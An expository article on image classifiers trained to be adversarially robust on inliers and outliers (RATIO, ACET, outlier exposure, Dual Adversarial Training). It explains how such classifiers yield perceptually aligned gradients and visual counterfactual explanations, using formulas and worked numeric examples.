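# Perceptually aligned gradients and visual counterfactuals from image classifiers robust on inliers and outliers

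## Background on image classifiers, adversarial examples and counterfactuals

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Because the network is differentiable, anyone with access to it can calculate which small change to the pixels would raise a chosen category's score fastest. This change is called the input gradient. For most classifiers it looks like random noise, but for some, following it alters the picture in ways people recognise. For example, antlers start to appear when a photograph of a horse is changed to raise its "deer" score. Such gradients are called perceptually aligned. The altered photograph is a visual counterfactual because it shows how the picture would have to differ for the classifier to label it "deer", which may help explain why the classifier labelled the original "horse".

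Researchers discovered gradients that people can interpret as a side effect of security work, in which they trained classifiers to withstand deliberate tampering with the kind of pictures they had to label (inliers). *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) extended that training to unrelated pictures (outliers) with a method called RATIO.

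### Scores, confidence and the input gradient

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, are 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A classifier therefore receives a colour photograph of a horse in this format as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The network turns these numbers into one score per class, called a logit, which can take any value. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but to keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only three and the logits are 4 for horse, 2 for deer and 1 for dog.

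The softmax function converts logits into shares that add up to one:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for picture $x$. The horse photograph gets probabilities of 84% for horse, 11% for deer and 4% for dog, and the largest probability is the classifier's confidence. Because the formula exponentiates the logits, a lead of a few units in one logit is enough for near-certainty. The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, so even for a photograph of a teapot, the classifier divides all the probability among classes such as horse, deer and dog.

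The input gradient for "deer" is another list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and each number is the rate at which the deer score changes as that value rises. The gradient has the same shape as the photograph, so people can display it as a picture, and much of the evidence on this subject began with such pictures.

### Why an ordinary gradient leads to noise

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that networks that otherwise generalised well misclassified some inputs that looked indistinguishable from regular ones. They guessed that such inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead attributed the errors to the networks' largely linear behaviour.

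The horse example shows how linearity can produce an adversarial example. Suppose every entry of the deer gradient is either +0.1 or −0.1, in no pattern that a person could see, and the other two logits do not change. Each of the 3,072 values is then moved by 0.009 in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. That is a little over two of the 255 brightness levels on a screen, too little for anyone to notice. Each change raises the deer logit slightly, and together they add 3,072 × 0.009 × 0.1, or about 2.8. Deer goes from 2 to 4.8, overtakes horse, and now has a share of 67%.

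Researchers usually compare such changes by their length. The l2 length is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squares of all 3,072 changes. The change above has length 0.5. A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the length. An adversarial example is a picture within the budget of the original that changes the classifier's answer although, in the definition of Augustin and colleagues, an oracle would still place it unambiguously in its original class. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one by up to ε. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Augustin and colleagues trained in 2020 had 96.2% accuracy on unchanged pictures and 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5.

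The attacker can keep going after the answer flips. In the toy example, doubling the length of the change to 1 raises the confidence in deer to 97%, and doubling it again raises it to 99.99%, though each value has still moved by only about nine brightness levels. Real networks are more complicated, since their gradients vary from pixel to pixel and shift as the image changes, but the outcome is much the same. When Augustin and colleagues altered a picture to raise an ordinary model's confidence in each of two classes, the confidence rose sharply at once in both cases, and only high-frequency noise appeared in the picture.

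*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial dataset to suggest why an ordinary classifier's gradient looks shapeless. One feature in the dataset agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the many others is a random number whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the correct label. A classifier that averages these weak features and ignores the strong one exceeds 99% accuracy. An attacker who shifts every weak feature towards the wrong label by twice the size of its mean reverses all the correlations, and accuracy drops below 1%. Ordinary training does not discourage reliance on weak features, because any correlation with the label, however faint, lowers the error. Photographs may also contain many faint regularities of this kind, though the proof covers only the artificial data. If they do, an ordinary classifier's gradient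 will spread over all of them and have no recognisable shape.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Because real networks bend, a single long step along the gradient is a poor attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. In its l2 form, each round computes the gradient $g_t$ at the current picture $z_t$, moves a distance $\alpha$ along it, and pulls the result back if it has strayed further than ε from the original photograph:

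$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\left(z_t + \alpha \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right)$$

The operator $\Pi$ pulls the image back and keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. Following the gradient of the loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks, pushes the image towards any wrong class. Following the gradient of one class score instead gives a targeted attack, for instance one that changes the prediction from horse to deer.

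Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make its average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training first lets an attacker change each picture so as to make the loss as large as the budget permits, and then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. In symbols:

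$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(y, \hat p_f(z)) \right]$$

PGD approximately solves the attacker's inner maximization, and training carries out the outer minimization. The horse image starts with a loss of 0.17 (minus the logarithm of 0.84). The attack of length 0.5 lowers the probability assigned to "horse" to 31% and raises the loss to 1.17. Adversarial training tries to reduce this higher loss, which the network can do only by no longer relying on patterns that a change of length 0.5 can reverse.

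None of this helps if PGD misses the perturbed images with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tested, with a budget that limited the change to each pixel value rather than the l2 length of the whole change. Later evaluations did not rely on PGD alone. In a 2020 comparison, Augustin and colleagues used an ensemble of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained adversarially at an l2 budget of 0.5 had 70.4% robust accuracy at that budget. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 90.8%, more than five points below the ordinary model's.

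### Outliers and overconfidence

All of this concerns pictures that belong to one of the classes. If the horse-deer-dog classifier is shown a house number instead, it should give each class a probability of one third. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, cannot be relied on to do this. The units of a ReLU network output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise (the proof also covers a close variant). The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the factor, so the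 softmax probability of one class approaches 1. Under a mild condition on the network, this happens for almost every starting input.

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Their experiments suggest that this restriction gives little protection. They scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped the values to the permitted range, and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. Without scaling, the classifier's average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. When an attack adjusted the noise to raise the confidence, the average reached 1.00, though the adjusted noise looked nothing like a CIFAR-10 image. The problem seems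 to come from the type of network rather than from classification itself, since Hein and colleagues also showed that a classifier based on distances to its training examples gives all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples. Adversarial training on inliers does not solve the problem, and RATIO is meant to do so.

### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision by describing what would have changed it, reached machine learning largely through law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses people who receive automated decisions under European data-protection rules. Its stock example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been approved with £45,000. Knowing this helps the applicant understand the refusal, contest it or act on it,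 without a description of the model's internals. In general form, the system returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values, with everything else the same, it would have returned $p'$. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. It describes only the model and does not claim that income causes creditworthiness.

To find one, Wachter and colleagues search for an input $x'$ that solves

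$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises the gap between the model's output and the desired output $y'$, the second penalises distance from the original $x$, and the procedure raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The results depend heavily on the distance function $d$. When they used plain Euclidean distance on a model that predicts law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, the search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for a race variable that can only be 0 or 1. They preferred a distance that adds up absolute changes, scaled by how much each variable normally varies, because it tends to change only a few variables.

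The difficulty is worse for images. Among pictures the classifier calls "deer", the one closest to the horse in Euclidean pixel distance is the static from the earlier example. It meets the definition of a counterfactual, and the classifier really would have answered "deer", but a person learns nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues saw this in 2017 and called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested two ways to distinguish it from a useful counterfactual. Attacks usually rely on a distance that favours small changes to many variables at once, and the pictures they produce seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual ought to come from a "possible world". They thought that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers until the space of real images was better described.

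After nearly a decade, there is still no agreed criterion for telling counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) recount the dispute in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. Browne and Swift argued in 2020 that neither distance nor possible worlds can settle the matter, and that only the meaning of the change to a person can. Zaher and colleagues agree that realism alone is not enough, because several groups have produced adversarial examples that look like plausible members of the data. But they think distance would work if it were computed from the internal features of an adversarially trained network.

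An adversarial example, as defined earlier, differs from a counterfactual only in the clause about an oracle, in practice a human observer. No term in the search corresponds to that clause, so the search can return either. One remedy is to confine the search to images that a separate generator can produce, but then it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the generator and how much from the classifier. The alternative is to use a classifier that changes its answer only when a person would see a reason to.

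### The first recognisable gradients

Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial training goes some way towards this. They displayed the loss gradients of classifiers trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then ran PGD with much larger budgets than in training, such as an l2 length of 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10. This produced noisy copies of the original for ordinary networks, while the pictures from adversarially trained networks often passed for members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory, and judged the pictures themselves, without independent raters or a numerical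 measure. Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier found that penalising the input gradient during training made targeted attacks on digits and letters resemble the target class. Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs, but by 2026 Zaher and colleagues could take the effect itself as a starting point.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), from the same MIT group, moved from altering images to generating them. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images, drew a blurry random starting point from it, and ran targeted PGD towards the class. With a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier, this produced recognisable images at 224 × 224 pixels, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and made rough sketches of animals look closer to photographs.

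Santurkar and colleagues' method beat BigGAN, then a leading image generator, by 259.0 to 233.1 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another network labels confidently. It did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). They attributed the high Inception Score to the fact that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often make other networks confident as well. The Fréchet distance is therefore the more reliable measure here, and by that measure the classifier had learned what many objects look like but not how to make convincing photographs of them.

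They also found a failure that matters whenever these pictures are used as explanations. To turn horses into zebras, they trained a classifier on only those two classes and followed its gradient, which usually added stripes. This did not work with one type of adversarial training. They suspected that the task is so easy that a classifier can rely on the background and learn little about the animals.

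## How the classifier is trained and how its counterfactuals are computed

RATIO adds a second term to adversarial training for images that belong to none of the classes. This term is based on two earlier methods, outlier exposure and ACET.

### From outlier exposure to RATIO

All of these methods use the cross-entropy loss, which compares the classifier's probabilities $\hat p$ with a target distribution $p$ over the $K$ classes:

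$$L(p, \hat p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log \hat p_j$$

For a photograph of a horse, the target is 1 for "horse" and 0 for every other class, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of "horse". Augustin and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign. This must be a mistake, because minimising the printed version would drive the probability of the correct class towards zero.

An outlier has no correct class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, therefore gave every class the same target, $1/K$. Their method trains on labelled inliers and a large collection of outliers together:

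$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[L(e_y, \hat p_f(x))\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[L(\mathbf{1}/K, \hat p_f(x))\big]$$

Here $e_y$ is the target that puts all the probability on the correct class $y$, $\mathbf{1}/K$ is the uniform target, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the outliers.

Suppose a ten-class classifier is given an image of a teapot, which belongs to none of its classes. If it gives each class 10%, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30, the lowest possible value. If it gives "dog" 90% and splits the rest evenly, each of the other nine classes gets about 1.1%, and the loss is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 4.50, or about 4.06. Almost all of that loss comes from the nine low-probability classes. At 99% for "dog" the loss rises to 6.12, but at 20% it is only 2.34, so the loss heavily penalizes confident predictions but barely penalizes slightly uneven ones.

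Hendrycks and colleagues mostly trained finished image classifiers with this objective for ten more passes through the data. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which left classification accuracy almost unchanged. The choice of outliers mattered more. When they used photographs distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. A large and varied set of real pictures worked much better, even against kinds of outlier it did not contain.

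Outlier exposure covers each outlier only as it stands. An attacker who may change the teapot slightly can usually make the classifier confident again, just as an attacker can change the label of a horse. Hein and colleagues had proposed a remedy in the same 2018 paper that proved ReLU networks overconfident. They called it Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training, or ACET. An attack first searches the neighbourhood of each outlier for the picture that makes the classifier most confident, and training then lowers the confidence there:

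$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[L(e_y, \hat p_f(x))\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(\mathbf{1}/K, \hat p_f(z))\Big]$$

Augustin and colleagues used this version of the formula in 2020. The original penalised the logarithm of the highest class probability, which they found harder to optimise. Both losses are lowest when all classes get equal probability, so the change is small. A bigger difference is that the original used smoothed noise as outliers, while the 2020 version used real photographs, which makes the task considerably harder.

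ACET still trains on unmodified inliers. RATIO replaces that part with adversarial training, so the attacker now works on both kinds of picture:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_i} L(e_y, \hat p_f(z))\Big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K, \hat p_f(z))\Big]$$

The budgets $\epsilon_i$ for inliers and $\epsilon_o$ for outliers can differ. The weight $\lambda$ can be read as the ratio of outliers to inliers among the pictures the classifier will be used on. If a share $p_i$ of those pictures are inliers and a share $p_o$ are outliers, the classifier's average loss is $p_i$ times the inlier term plus $p_o$ times the outlier term. Dividing by $p_i$ does not change which classifier is best, and it gives the formula above with $\lambda = p_o/p_i$. On CIFAR, the training batches held 128 inliers and 128 outliers,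 which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, or equal numbers of inliers and outliers in use.

Augustin and colleagues had reason to expect the outlier term to also change how the classifier handles inliers. An attack on an outlier, such as a teapot photograph, looks for any pattern that raises the confidence in some class, and training then removes that pattern's effect. A pattern that no longer raises the confidence in "deer" on a teapot should also raise it less on a horse. ACET gives this some support, since it produced a fair amount of robustness on inliers without attacking them during training.

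### Budgets, attack steps and outlier sets

The 2020 experiments used the CIFAR datasets, SVHN (images of house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "frog".

| Setting | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Inlier budget (l2) | 0.25 or 0.5 | 1.75 or 3.5 |
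| Outlier budget (l2) | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Attack steps on inliers | 7 | 7 |
| Attack steps on outliers | 20, rising to 40 | 10 |
| Outliers | 80 Million Tiny Images | ImageNet classes outside the nine groups |

The budgets for the large photographs are all seven times those for the small ones. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many colour values, and if each value changes by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the whole change grows with the square root of the number of values. Both columns therefore allow the same average change per value. An outlier budget of 1.0 on a small photograph lets the attacker change every value by about five of the 255 brightness levels.

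On the small pictures each attack step has length 0.1, so an attack on an inlier can reach the edge of its budget within seven steps. Augustin and colleagues gave the outlier attack more steps because its budget is larger, so the outlier half of a CIFAR batch takes about three to six times as many attack steps as the inlier half. On Restricted ImageNet this would have taken too much computation, and they stopped at ten steps. They also added 128 unmodified inliers to each Restricted ImageNet batch as a third group, because the classifiers with the larger inlier budget had unexpectedly lost accuracy on ordinary photographs.

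The training differed from textbook adversarial training in one detail. The attack on an inlier maximised the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, instead of the cross-entropy. With only seven steps, this found images with a higher cross-entropy than maximising the cross-entropy directly did. The network's weights were still updated using the gradient of the cross-entropy.

The budgets must be limited, because a large enough perturbation can change what the image shows. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Augustin and colleagues saw recognisable class features appear from a perturbation length of about 1.0 and doubted that training should demand robustness beyond that point. The same concern applies to outliers. If the attack adds antlers to a teapot, the uniform target trains the classifier to ignore antlers. Budgets can also be too small. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*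 (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with five l2 budgets. The budget of 0.1 was too small for realistic counterfactuals, those from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar pictures, and 1.0 brought more artefacts.

Augustin and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking robust accuracy on the test images, which makes the reported figures slightly too favourable. This probably helped the adversarially trained comparison models most, since their robustness tends to peak and then decline, while RATIO's was highest at the end of training.

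80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures gathered from the web, served as a stand-in for all natural images. Its creators at MIT withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and pictures, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still used it for the CIFAR experiments in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, so replicating either work exactly requires a copy that someone has kept.

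The contents of the outlier set can also affect the explanations. On CIFAR-100, most of the failed counterfactuals involved the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Augustin and colleagues suspected that this was because the outlier set contains many photographs of people, so the classifier had to be confident about people in the CIFAR-100 half of each batch and undecided about them in the outlier half. On SVHN, by contrast, the web photographs in the outlier set look so little like house numbers that the network could separate them easily, which may be why the outlier term added less robustness there.

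### Why ACET alone was unstable

Adversarial training works only if the attack finds something close to the worst picture in the neighbourhood. With ACET on CIFAR-10, even 20 attack steps were often too few, and the network gradually became less robust. Augustin and colleagues increased the number of steps to 40 during training, but the larger of their two networks, a ResNet50, still failed every time. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 test pictures ended close to 0.1, which with ten classes means it no longer distinguished between them.

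Augustin and colleagues obtained a working ACET model for CIFAR-10 only with the smaller ResNet18 and a shorter training run. They obtained none for CIFAR-100, where the attack failed with both networks. The ACET figures for CIFAR-10 therefore come from a smaller network than the RATIO figures, so the gap between them can't be attributed to method alone. RATIO uses the same outlier loss and trained without trouble. They thought that the adversarial training on inliers stabilised it, but did not test why.

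### Rescaling confidence by temperature

RATIO is trained on as many outliers as inliers, which makes it underconfident on inliers. A blurry horse, for example, could be an outlier, so RATIO assigns it less confidence than its accuracy on horses would justify. The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. On 2,000 CIFAR-10-style pictures, the error was 26.1% for RATIO with an inlier budget of 0.25 and 2.0% for adversarial training with a budget of 0.5.

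This is not a defect of the training, since the classifier is reasonably well calibrated for the mixture of inliers and outliers it was trained on. On a test set of half inliers and half outliers with random labels, RATIO's calibration error fell from 20.0% to 6.6%, while that of the adversarially trained classifier rose from 1.1% to 24.2%. But these differences in calibration make the confidences of different models incomparable. If one classifier assigns 90% confidence where another would assign 60% on the same evidence, a counterfactual that reaches 90% means something different for each.

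Temperature rescaling corrects for this. It divides every logit by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme, and one above 1 makes them more even. The horse photograph in the earlier example has logits of 4, 2 and 1, which give "horse" a probability of 84%. This would become 99% with $T = 0.43$, the value for RATIO on CIFAR-10, and 69% with $T = 1.61$, the value for the ordinary classifier. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy and robust accuracy do not change. Augustin and colleagues tried 500 temperatures for each model and kept the one with the lowest calibration error on pictures outside the training set. This reduced RATIO's calibration error on the 2,000 pictures from 26.1% to 4.6%.

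### Computing a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues traded closeness to the original against the desired answer, with a weight that the search had to adjust. Augustin and colleagues fix the distance instead. For a picture $x$, a target class $t$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the counterfactual is the picture within the budget to which the classifier gives the highest probability of $t$:

$$x^{(t)} = \underset{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \|z-x\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max} \; \hat p_{f,t}(z)$$

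A budget is easier to interpret than a weight because it describes how far the picture may change. Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, searches for the picture in 500 steps, without a separate generator. The search is not guaranteed to find the best picture. If no antlers appear, the classifier may not have learned to recognize antlers, the budget may be too small, or the search may have stopped at a poor solution.

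The main comparisons use test images that every model misclassified, with two counterfactuals for each. For a dog that all the models label as some other animal, maximising confidence in "dog" shows how the image would have to change for the classifier to get it right. Maximising confidence in the class the classifier wrongly chose exaggerates the features that already support the mistake. This second image also counts as a counterfactual because the definition allows the target to be the class the classifier already prefers.

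They repeated both searches with budgets from 0.5 to 3.0 on the small pictures and up to 21 on Restricted ImageNet, and printed the confidence beside each result so that a viewer can see whether it rises before or after the recognisable features appear. The largest budget is six to twelve times the budget used on inliers during training. Training did not directly constrain the classifier at that distance, so any dog features that emerge there are a by-product of what it learned closer to the original.

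The sample is unusual because Augustin and colleagues selected misclassified pictures. Only 70 CIFAR-10 test pictures were misclassified by every model, and some are plainly mislabeled. On SVHN there were 199, and the label was often wrong or referred to a digit at the edge of the picture. To guard against cherry-picking, they also printed 48 random examples from each group. The counterfactuals may still differ for ordinary pictures that the classifier gets right.

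When the same search started from an outlier, they maximised confidence in the class with the highest initial probability, to see whether visible features of that class appeared when confidence was high.

### Sparser changes with an l1.5 budget

The l2 budget has side effects that get worse as images get larger. On Restricted ImageNet, new features often looked like a transparent layer over the original image, and some counterfactuals contained several dog heads. Augustin and colleagues attributed this to the l2 norm, which favours many small changes over a few large ones, and suggested a more localised budget. Boreiko and colleagues, from the same group in Tübingen, found that l2 counterfactuals on full ImageNet changed the whole image, including background unrelated to the object, and introduced such a budget in 2022.

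Their budget limits the l1.5 length, which belongs to the family

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with $p = 1.5$ instead of 2. The value of $p$ determines how the budget is best divided among pixels. If $w_i$ is the gradient for colour value $i$, the most effective change to that value is proportional to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, until the value reaches 0 or 1. With $p = 2$ the change is proportional to the gradient, and with $p = 1.5$ it is proportional to the gradient squared. Suppose the gradient is ten times weaker in the background than on the animal, but the background has a hundred times as many pixels. Under l2, each background pixel changes a tenth as much as a pixel on the animal, and the background as a whole changes ten times as much as the animal. Under l1.5, each background pixel changes a hundredth as much, and the two totals are equal.

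As $p$ approaches 1, nearly the whole budget goes to the few pixels with the strongest gradient, which move to the limit of the permitted range. Boreiko and colleagues saw this in l1 counterfactuals, where single pixels of a dung beetle turned unnatural, extreme colours. They chose $p = 1.5$ as a compromise between changes that are too scattered and too concentrated. The l1.5 budgets were 50 on ImageNet and 6 on CIFAR-10. These budgets cannot be compared directly with l2 budgets such as 12, because the two norms are on different scales.

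Auto-PGD does not work for l1.5, since it has to pull the picture back inside the budget after each step and no efficient way of doing so is known for this length. Boreiko and colleagues turned to the Frank-Wolfe method, which never leaves the permitted region. Each step computes the gradient, finds the picture $s^k$ within the budget that would raise the target score most if the gradient stayed constant, and moves part of the way towards it:

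$$x^{k+1} = (1-\gamma^k)\,x^k + \gamma^k s^k$$

Each Frank-Wolfe step moves along the line between two permitted images, so the result is also permitted and needs no correction. Auto-Frank-Wolfe adapts the step fraction $\gamma^k$ to the number of steps available. It also keeps colour values between 0 and 1 when it searches for $s^k$, the image it moves towards, whereas earlier attacks of this type ignored these limits and clipped the result afterwards. It runs 75 steps from each of five starting points, with confidences rescaled by temperature.

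The classifier has to be robust to the kind of change the budget allows. A network robust only to l2 attacks may still be fooled by a concentrated change, so Boreiko and colleagues trained an l2-trained ImageNet network for three more passes against several kinds of attack. With this classifier, the l1.5 counterfactuals had a slightly better average Fréchet distance than the l2 ones (14.8 against 15.5). With the original network, the l2 counterfactuals were better (15.6 against 16.4). The argument for l1.5 therefore depends more on where the changes fall than on overall realism, and it requires a classifier with the matching robustness.

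No single budget suited every ImageNet picture. Some needed only a subtle change to move to a related class, others needed a large change of colour or shape, and for a pair such as "paddle" and "bearskin" all the methods failed within the budgets. Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting the user vary the budget and watch the picture change.

### Dual Adversarial Training

RATIO uses attacked outliers to teach the classifier when to be unsure. Yin and colleagues use them to teach it what real pictures look like. Their 2026 method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), keeps adversarial training on inliers and replaces the outlier term. It relies on information in the logits that the softmax discards. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −1 and −2, because only the differences between them count. The overall level is free to carry another meaning, and the method reads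 it as an energy, which should be low for pictures that resemble the training data:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}$$

The two sets of logits have energies of about −4.2 and −1.2. To make the energy meaningful, training has to lower it for real pictures and raise it for generated ones. DAT does so with the loss of a two-way classifier that tells real from generated:

$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log \sigma(-E(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x))\big)\big]$$

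The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the negated energy into an estimated probability that the picture is real. At an energy of −4.2, this probability is 98.5%. The loss is then about 0.015 if the picture is real and 4.2 if it is generated.

The classifier itself is used to generate the pictures. For each one, the procedure picks a random class, such as "deer", and changes an outlier image by following the gradient that raises the logit for that class. On CIFAR-10 it takes up to 40 or 50 steps of length 0.1, starting with a small number and increasing it during training. The distance from the starting image has no set limit, so it can reach 4 or 5, compared with 1.0 in RATIO. Yin and colleagues also tried lowering the overall energy without first choosing a class, but training then often diverged.

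DAT differs most clearly from RATIO when the search succeeds, for example by turning a teapot into a passable deer. RATIO's outlier term would train the classifier to give every class a probability of 10%, and so to disregard the deer features the search has just produced. DAT's term raises the energy of the picture but does not require the class probabilities to be equal. The pressure to raise the energy also weakens as the generated pictures improve. If they were indistinguishable from real ones, the two halves of the loss would cancel at an energy of 0. The drawback is that nothing in DAT's objective trains the classifier to have low confidence on outliers, and DAT is generally worse than RATIO at detecting them.

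Training has two stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training, which anyone who already has a robust classifier can skip. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues started from an adversarially trained network released with the RATIO code. The second stage adds the real-versus-generated loss with equal weight. Before this stage, they freeze the network's batch normalisation, which rescales internal values using statistics of the current batch, because the new loss otherwise oscillated and did not converge. The second stage took 26 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, after 300 in the first, and less than one pass for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

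In a test on ImageNet, adversarial training on inliers also kept the gradients of the class scores bounded. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training during the second stage, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude. An earlier method of the same type had needed an explicit gradient penalty to keep them bounded. Yin and colleagues also process the inliers twice, with strong distortions for the classification loss and only mild ones for the real-versus-generated loss, because heavily distorted photographs would otherwise count as examples of real pictures.

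DAT does not need an outlier set as large as 80 Million Tiny Images. On ImageNet, where Yin and colleagues drew outliers from another photograph collection, increasing their number from 1,000 to 300,000 improved the Fréchet distance by only about 0.3. On CIFAR-10, training also worked when the search started from pure random noise and took larger and more numerous steps, though the generated pictures were worse. Noise had failed in outlier exposure because the network was trained on it unchanged and soon learned to recognise it. In DAT, the search moves the noise much closer to a photograph before the network is trained on it.

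DAT computes a counterfactual by starting from an ordinary photograph and following the gradient of the target class's logit within a budget, whereas RATIO follows the gradient of the class's probability. The logarithm of that probability equals the logit plus the energy $E(x)$, so a search for high probability can succeed partly by raising the energy, which makes the picture less like a real one. Raising the energy does not help a search on the logit alone. One weakness of Yin and colleagues' comparison is that it matches counterfactuals at similar confidence but mentions no temperature rescaling. In their separate calibration test, without rescaling, RATIO's calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 19.35%, against 1.73% for DAT. Part of the extra budget that RATIO needs to reach a given confidence may therefore reflect its underconfidence on inliers.

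## Theories of why robust classifiers have meaningful gradients

RATIO and DAT both compute counterfactuals by following gradients, and it is natural to expect an accurate classifier to have sensible ones. Accuracy does not guarantee this, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed in a few lines. Take any classifier and add the same number $g(x)$ to all its logits, where $g$ can be any function of the picture:

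$$\tilde f_k(x) = f_k(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_k(x)$ doesn't change the softmax probabilities, the prediction or the loss. But the input gradient of the logit for class $k$ becomes $\nabla f_k + \nabla g$. Suppose the gradient of $g$ at a photograph of a horse is a drawing of a teapot. If the drawing is strong enough, the modified classifier's gradient for "deer" at that photograph shows a teapot, even though its probabilities match the original classifier's on every image.

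The added function cancels if the search follows a probability instead of a logit, because the gradient is then

$$\nabla \log \hat p_t = \nabla f_t - \sum_j \hat p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding the same function $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to each logit's gradient. These copies cancel in the gradient of a log probability because the probabilities sum to one. The addition therefore cannot affect RATIO's counterfactuals, which are generated by maximising a probability. It can affect DAT's, which are generated by increasing a logit, unless training fixes the common level of the logits.

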